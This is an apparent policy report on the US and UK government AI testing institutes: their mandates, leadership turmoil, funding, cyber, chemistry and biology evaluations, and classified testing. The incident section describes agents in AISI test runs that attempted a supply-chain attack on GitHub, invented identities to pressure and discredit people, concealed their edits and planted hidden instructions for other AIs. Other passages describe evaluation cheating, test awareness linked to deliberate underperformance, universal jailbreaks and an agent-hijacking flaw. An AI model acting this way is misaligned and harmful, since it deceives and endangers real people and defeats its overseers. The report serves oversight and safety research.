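The center's mandate puts it in charge of only "unclassified" evaluations. This suits NIST, a civilian agency whose measurements are trusted because other laboratories can repeat them. But it is a serious limit on a body that studies weapons, because most of the threat information that a separate track needs is classified. The center can still take part in classified work, since its mandate also includes developing and carrying out evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

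A large share of the mandate concerns other countries. The center compares American models with those of adversaries, tracks how widely people adopt foreign systems, and assesses which country is ahead. It also checks adversaries' models for signs of foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone control or sabotage a system. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. This work resembles counterintelligence more than counter-terrorism, because the suspect is the model's developer or the state behind it, not a criminal who uses the model.

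The center also has a diplomatic duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. British ministers have reportedly sought the power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, which could give the UK institute, the center's closest partner, a legal right of access. It looks like the center would have to oppose such a law.

This duty can conflict with the center's testing. If its staff find a serious flaw in an American model, they give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. That need not distort the test results, but it gives the staff's superiors a reason to withhold them. The FBI's weapons directorate had no comparable duty to defend the chemical industry abroad.

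### What the developers and the center exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the center in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, and a Commerce spokesperson said in May 2026 that they were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda normally state what the parties intend without creating legally enforceable duties. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also made agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five.

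The developers let the center test models before release and study them afterwards. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, they also provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

In return, the center contributes expertise in measurement, shares information with the developers, and can arrange tests in classified settings. A company may know its own model thoroughly without knowing which chemical advice would matter to a real weapons programme. Someone with the right clearance might know, and could at least tell the company that a particular kind of answer needs a stronger filter.

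Companies also have political reasons to take part. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements. He said the center was the right place for voluntary work with industry and that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. Federal testing gives developers an argument against separate state rules, and they would find mandatory licensing much more burdensome than voluntary tests.

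No public description of the agreements mentions a duty to delay a release if the center finds something alarming. The details have also become harder to check. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cited press reports that the center had taken down documents about its agreements. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact, but by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

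### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, and removed him after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. That is plausible, since Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as open about his disdain for the company. But the administration knew Burns had worked there when it picked him, so either someone with enough influence to reverse the choice objected late, or hostility towards Anthropic wasn't the reason.

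His successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Nobody gave a reason, and the Commerce Department promised a new director in the coming weeks (Quartz, 2026). In the meantime, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Raman had become director of NIST only in June, and he still held both jobs in November.

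Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, explain the missing documents about the agreements, and respond to reports that officials had blocked the center from publishing its assessments. He also asked how the department would handle risks from Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, while the center had no permanent head. He set a deadline of 1 September.

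The letter is better evidence of concern in Congress than of what happened inside the center. Khanna took his main charges from press reports, and he treated Fall's departure as a dismissal although the Commerce Department called it a resignation. As a member of the minority party, he also could not force Lutnick to answer. His complaint about publication concerned propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which is a real problem but far removed from the risk of mass casualties. Democrats as well as Republicans therefore want the center to work on rivalry with China, and a body this small has to take time from other work to do so.

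### The plan to move three officials

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the report, which did not name the officials. They were to report to Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the center's leaders closer to those making decisions about AI.

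The White House was already involved in the center. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly with him six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns joined and left. If this account is right, Lutnick gave up some control himself, well before anyone planned to move staff.

No one has publicly confirmed that the three officials formally transferred. The best evidence is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November by Garance Burke. Two former government officials told Burke that officials at the center had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

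The chain of command seems to have changed, even if the jobs have stayed in the same place. An informal arrangement is quick to set up and useful in an emergency, but it makes responsibility hard to trace. Lutnick still answers to Congress for the center, while some of its officials may take directions from people who do not work for him. A committee trying to find out who held back a report would first have to work out whom to ask. This makes it harder to establish the independent oversight that a separate track needs.

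In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy as his AI "czar". He also created a Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring together federal work on AI and the government's dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Clayton does not run the center, but he now coordinates the system that receives its findings.

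### Little money and no statute

The center receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press put this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. The AP also called the center "tiny" and reported that staff had left, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. The gap is striking because four of the five developers that have agreements with the center are American, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, an American company. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

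The shortage may already be affecting the center's results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside some of their 2026 models and found several vulnerabilities credited to the UK institute and none to the US center. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers choose what to include in these documents, and a weakness the center found using secret information might never appear in them.

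The center also has little protection in law. Trump's order on terminology does not change statutes, so his administration could hardly have used it to rename the center if Congress had named it in an act. Lutnick had already changed the name and mission in 2025 with a press statement. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the original institute in law, but Congress did not pass it.

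A statute could give the center fixed duties, publication requirements, and a director whom officials could not remove without explanation, but it would not necessarily give the center any power over developers. Britain has had a similar argument about its institute, where the main worry is that companies might refuse access. The more pressing problem in Washington in 2026 was that the government kept changing its mind about the center.

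### Promotion or displacement?

Some observers think the White House is raising the center's standing, and told the Associated Press that officials closer to Trump could have more prominence and perhaps more funding. This view has some merit. One test of a separate track is whether someone can act on the findings, and a national cyber director can get the attention of the president and other agencies far more easily than a laboratory inside NIST. The center also had agreements with more developers in 2026 than ever before, and Reuters reports that it has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release.

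Others fear that politicians will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan technical experts would make policy on such powerful technology. They could still do so while the center reports informally to the White House, but staff who answer to the president's advisers probably have less freedom to publish an unwelcome result.

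Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that other agencies are displacing the center. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the lead on secure release of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which only have to consult Commerce. Officials also told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, amid what Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* called a fight over who gets to review the most powerful models.

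Even the center's role as industry's main contact in government has weakened. The center is meant to receive companies' warnings about AI safety, but when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, it contacted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. One case proves little, and a large company will naturally call a cabinet member if it can.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if one separates the center's staff from its institutional standing. Its specialists know how to test models, and developers are used to working with them. The NSA could recruit its own evaluators, but they would need time to build the same relationships, and some companies might be less willing to hand an unprotected model to a spy agency. The White House therefore has good reason to want the center's senior staff close by, even if it has no interest in building up the center.

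Ordinary rivalry could also explain much of this. The only reason the White House official gave for the transfer was poor coordination with Commerce, and no one has published a plan for a new security body built around the center. If the government had intended to promote the center, it would probably have appointed a permanent director and increased its funding, but by early November it had done neither.

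## What do the institutes test, and what have they found?

The US center's testers do much the same work as those in Britain, whoever directs the center. They obtain a model, set it tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might want done, score the results and report them to the developer. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement by the UK institute (AISI), describes three methods. Automated assessments give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts spend time exploring what the model can do and trying to break its safeguards. Human uplift evaluations use studies with real participants to measure how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

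The most detailed results that the institutes have published concern hacking.

### Which version of the model?

A model's score depends heavily on which version the testers receive. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US center's report on a Chinese model, distinguishes system-level safeguards, which are filters and similar controls that the developer runs around a model, from model-level safeguards, which are the refusals a model learned in training. To measure the abilities of three American models, the center used versions without the system-level safeguards. It left the model-level safeguards in place, so a model could still refuse a task and be scored as if it were unable to do it. To test safeguards, the center used the public versions of the American models.

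Testers also limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, a model may use on a task. AISI has found that a higher limit changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and the apparent speed of progress. A tester who sets the limit too low may therefore judge a model safe when a criminal could misuse it by letting it run longer.

A model can inflate its score by cheating, which means getting the answer in a way the designers did not intend, such as finding a published solution. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and the US center's research blog covers the same problem. To learn whether a model really hacked its target, testers have to go through the record of what it did, which can run to millions of tokens.

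A model may also work out who is testing it. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, its engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This ability would make it easier for an agent to do badly on tests deliberately.

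### Chemistry and biology

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026 under a research agreement with the US center, has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government picked chemistry. DualChem's questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) concentrated on openly harmful requests.

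Scale gave the test to about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the answers right, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

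It is hard to translate 67% accuracy into a level of danger. If a model had an independent 67% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, it would get the whole procedure right about 2% of the time (0.67^10 ≈ 0.018). But a person can ask again, compare answers, or notice that a step has failed, so the real figure could be much higher. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but no novices took part. DualChem measures how models answer questions, and uplift also depends on what people can do with the answers.

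Scale keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. Scale also builds testing systems for governments and companies, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could easily repeat the exercise in any other field the government cares about.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the US center asked the model sensitive biology questions and scored whether it complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models. This is good evidence of how readily it helps, but a confident answer full of mistakes could have scored as well as a correct one. Expert graders can catch such mistakes, especially in long-form tasks, where the model has to write out a full plan. But their time is expensive, and they can disagree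 about whether a plan would work.

Studies with people come closest to what governments want to know, and they need a lot of people. Suppose again that 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 25 of 100 complete it with one. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of people in each group. Here the uplift is 15 percentage points, give or take about 10. With only 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would be about 23 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the model had made no difference. Recruiting and supervising 200 novices takes a long time, and developers may have replaced the model before the study ends. Researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for real pathogens, and then judge how far success with those would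 carry over.

The UK institute's latest biology work, published on 26 October 2026, includes two studies of specialised tools. In one, researchers studied filtering dangerous data out of the training material for open-weight protein models. They found that filtering worked and was selective, but might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training by whoever holds the weights. In the other, they tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. Some developers let only approved users have such tools, which achieves little if an agent can recreate the tool from the scientific paper.

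### Breaking into networks

AISI tests models' hacking ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task requires a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. AISI uses a set of 70 of these tasks for comparisons over time. The easiest 18 are at the level of people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight are at the level of experts with more than ten years in the field. The cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step, without human help.

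One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the next-best model averaged 16 steps and that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level narrow tasks.

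A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the later version was better at it. Two models with the same success rate of about 45%, given ten attempts each, would differ by at least three successes roughly a quarter of the time.

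AISI cautiously concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had gained access to them. The designers of The Last Ones had deliberately left a way through, and finding a planted weakness is easier than finding one nobody knows is there.

The institute built its next major test, Zero Energy, to remove that advantage. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test aims to find out whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path in a company network where none has been planted. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

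AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Full successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |
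| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a reliable ability. A model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly less certain because it covers only the runs that finished, and the unfinished runs may have been going badly. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much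 longer.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested both models without their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. Over 15 hours, a bank's security staff would have many chances to notice an intruder, but a small charity may have nobody watching, which makes the simulation closer to its real situation.

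The cost matters as much as the success rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a criminal with a model without safeguards and a foothold in each network could attack 100 such networks for about $17,000. A criminal who hired human experts could attack far fewer for the same money.

OpenAI rates both models as "Critical" for cyber security, the rating at which, by OpenAI's own definition, a model can do one of two things without detailed human direction. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. AISI said that its results support the rating. (The US government has a separate, classified benchmark for deciding which models need special handling.)

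In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security firm Irregular tested the model with challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any at the top level, called Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved only 30% of the medium challenges, fewer than of the hard ones, so human difficulty labels are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult. Together, the two tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra can defeat an ordinary, well-designed network, but that the best-protected targets may still be beyond it.

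### What did developers change?

In a safeguard test, testers try to get harmful help from the protected model by finding a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for almost any request. One success proves that a weakness exists, but testers who fail may simply not have found one in the time they had. Other public bodies sometimes run such tests, and Congress's auditors have tested chatbots too, but the institutes can test models before release and with the developer's help.

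In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes, and AISI published its own. OpenAI wrote that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its filters and policy enforcement in response.

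Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that guard its models against weapons requests. Their testers found several ways past the filters, including a universal jailbreak that a simple patch would not have fixed, so Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards. The two accounts are good evidence that testing can improve a product, but the developers chose which examples to publish, and a company has little reason to publicise a report it ignored.

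In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can repair each weakness the technique finds, but automation makes it easy to look for the next one.

Developers have nevertheless made jailbreaks harder. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Repeated attempts reduce this benefit. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Attempts are not independent, though, and repeated ones may get a user noticed, because OpenAI monitors accounts and makes the model refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks that testers found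 earlier, so that old weaknesses do not return.

OpenAI credits the improvement to both internal and external testing, and does not say how much the institutes contributed. The changes were voluntary. When the UK institute was new, techUK (2024) noted that the institute's evaluations were meant to give early warning of harm, not to label a system safe or unsafe.

### Agents that attacked real people

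The UK institute's testing caused a serious incident in July 2026, which it disclosed on 4 August. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. To see what the models could do at their best, the testers had turned off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents access to the open internet.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI stressed that the great majority of runs went as intended. But the figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

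The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will use. A Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to people directly and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

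SC Media, citing Reuters, identified the person who exposed the code as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer, and the agent used another false account to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that they failed more because of human vigilance than because of any technical barrier.

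AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

The testers had deliberately connected the sandbox to the internet, so the agents did not escape from it. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them not to. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go outside the challenge to solve it. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed, so the error explains only part of the behaviour. The investigators could not establish when the agents knew they were dealing with real people, so it is unclear whether they were willing to deceive a stranger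 to finish a task or mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

The institute paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and, with help from the NCSC, changed how it runs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their surroundings. The institute then resumed most of its testing. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures had contributed alongside the weak containment.

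Tighter internet controls make a test safer but can make it less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. The concern is not limited to Mythos 5. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it blamed on a faulty setup in an outside company's testing environment. The radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, and later deployed a filter to detect aggressive model behaviour in real time. Such a pause is a sensible precaution after an accident, but it can cut off the early access that government testers depend on.

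The incident involved no malicious person and did little damage, so it does not count as catastrophic misuse, but it exposed a gap in oversight. The institute investigated itself and published the results voluntarily, and it planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. If it had kept the incident quiet, only GitHub, the developers and a few people who had dealt with the agents could have disclosed it.

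### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the institutes' main method, which is to test a model before release and have the developer fix what they find. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where nobody can monitor it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The US center published its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the release.

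Both institutes now measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model to a closed model that performed similarly and compares their release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

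The estimate fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, less well. On the narrow tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking, so it was more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. The score also does not show whether a model stalled on a range because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

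The US center, using different tests, also placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. In one test, models had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also solved 39% of 285 hacking puzzles, while the center estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4-Pro from a smaller sample. The two Chinese models scored almost the same on general software and science tests, so V4-Pro seems to trail mainly in hacking.

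Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed, and found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws. Building a working attack is a different task, and the center's results suggest that GLM-5.2 was much further behind at it. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in one comparison, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made some of the largest advances in their models' hacking ability during those months.

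The safeguards on GLM-5.2 worked only partly even before anyone tampered with them. In the CAISI assessment, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* concluded that open models were close to the frontier in ability but far behind it in safety. Stronger refusals would have helped against casual misuse, but a determined user can usually train them away.

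Open models are also cheap to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but hardly at all when the model always gets stuck at the same step.

Testing is still useful when it cannot change the model. The institutes can warn defenders about what is coming, and the lag gives an idea of how long they have to prepare. The institutes can also assess a model before its weights are public, as they seem to have done with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a joint preliminary assessment, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Filtering training data, which AISI studied in protein models, is also promising because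 the protection is released with the weights, though fine-tuning may undo it.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, people could download one capable of solving Zero Energy between March and June 2027, and its developer could not cut them off by closing an account. Counting from the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra would give earlier dates. The projection is rough because AISI measured the lag before open developers had tried to match April's advances, and it warned that its result was not a prediction of whether they would succeed.

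## How does classified testing work, and what does secrecy cost?

Most tests the institutes have published rely on knowledge that any expert in the field could have, but answering some questions about a model requires more. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know how to build one, and governments keep that knowledge secret.

### Why some tests need secrets

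The US Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has seen it. A developer's own staff therefore can't properly check a model's answers about weapon design. Hardly any of them know the right answers, and outsiders who do aren't allowed to tell them. A model can also fluently describe a design that would never work, and only someone with weapons experience would notice.

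Tests based on intelligence about attackers also need to be kept secret. If a group keeps failing at one stage of making a chemical weapon and testers concentrate on that stage, the group would learn from the choice of questions what the agency knows, and perhaps who its source is, even if the chemistry is in a textbook.

Software flaws need secrecy for a shorter time, until users have installed a fix. An example from late 2026 involved the encryption that protects payments and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US center and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of code-breaking. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with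 enough computing power. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. If they had published the full mathematics before banks and browsers moved to those standards, attackers could have used it.

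### Moving the model in, or the secrets out

A government can test a model in a classified facility, where cleared staff work on computers with no connection to the public internet. The developer has to supply either a copy of the weights or a secure connection to the model. Cleared experts question the model and grade its answers. Their findings are usually secret, so someone has to write a version that the developer can act on without learning which details in the model's answers were correct.

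Officials can also write down warning signs in terms general enough to share outside the classified setting. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic in both ways. Starting in April 2024, its experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such a setting.

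The detailed findings stayed secret, but in August 2025 Anthropic published results from the next stage. The NNSA had drawn up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, and tested it on hundreds of invented messages. The classifier caught 94.8% of the messages about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. Anthropic then began running it on real conversations with Claude.

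These are good results for a first version, but a test on invented messages can't show how well the classifier works in real use. It missed about one weapons message in 19, and someone who finds wording that gets past it can use that wording again. The test produced no false alarms, but if it had included 100 harmless messages, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3% by the rule of three, or 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic did see false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons.

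### The TRAINS Taskforce

The NNSA's work with Anthropic covered one kind of weapon and one developer. To coordinate such work across government, the US center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 and still chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the NSA
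- the Energy Department, including ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies. It deals with nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop tests and assess risks together, and they share experts and equipment.

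This provides much of the cleared staff and threat information that a separate track needs. The center has no weapons laboratories, but its partners do, and developers already know the center. However, the taskforce's growing membership is weak evidence that it is doing more work. NIST gives no budget or staff numbers for the taskforce and no count of its classified tests. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, the center itself had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

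### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The taskforce advises and tests, but it has no formal threshold at which a model becomes a matter for the state. Trump created one for hacking on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. The agencies in charge develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
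2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Officials share the assessment with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
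5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The government could have a model well over a month before ordinary customers do, because the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Trump had rejected an earlier version with a 90-day period hours before he was due to sign it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes him explaining that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

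Thirty days is enough time to run a good existing test. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to break into the UK institute's Zero Energy network. But that network took five months to build, so an agency that finds an unfamiliar danger in a new model may not have time to design a test for it. A laboratory study with 200 novices would also take longer than 30 days.

The order states that this section of it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A separate provision requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry, where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Another provision deals with prosecuting criminals who use AI.

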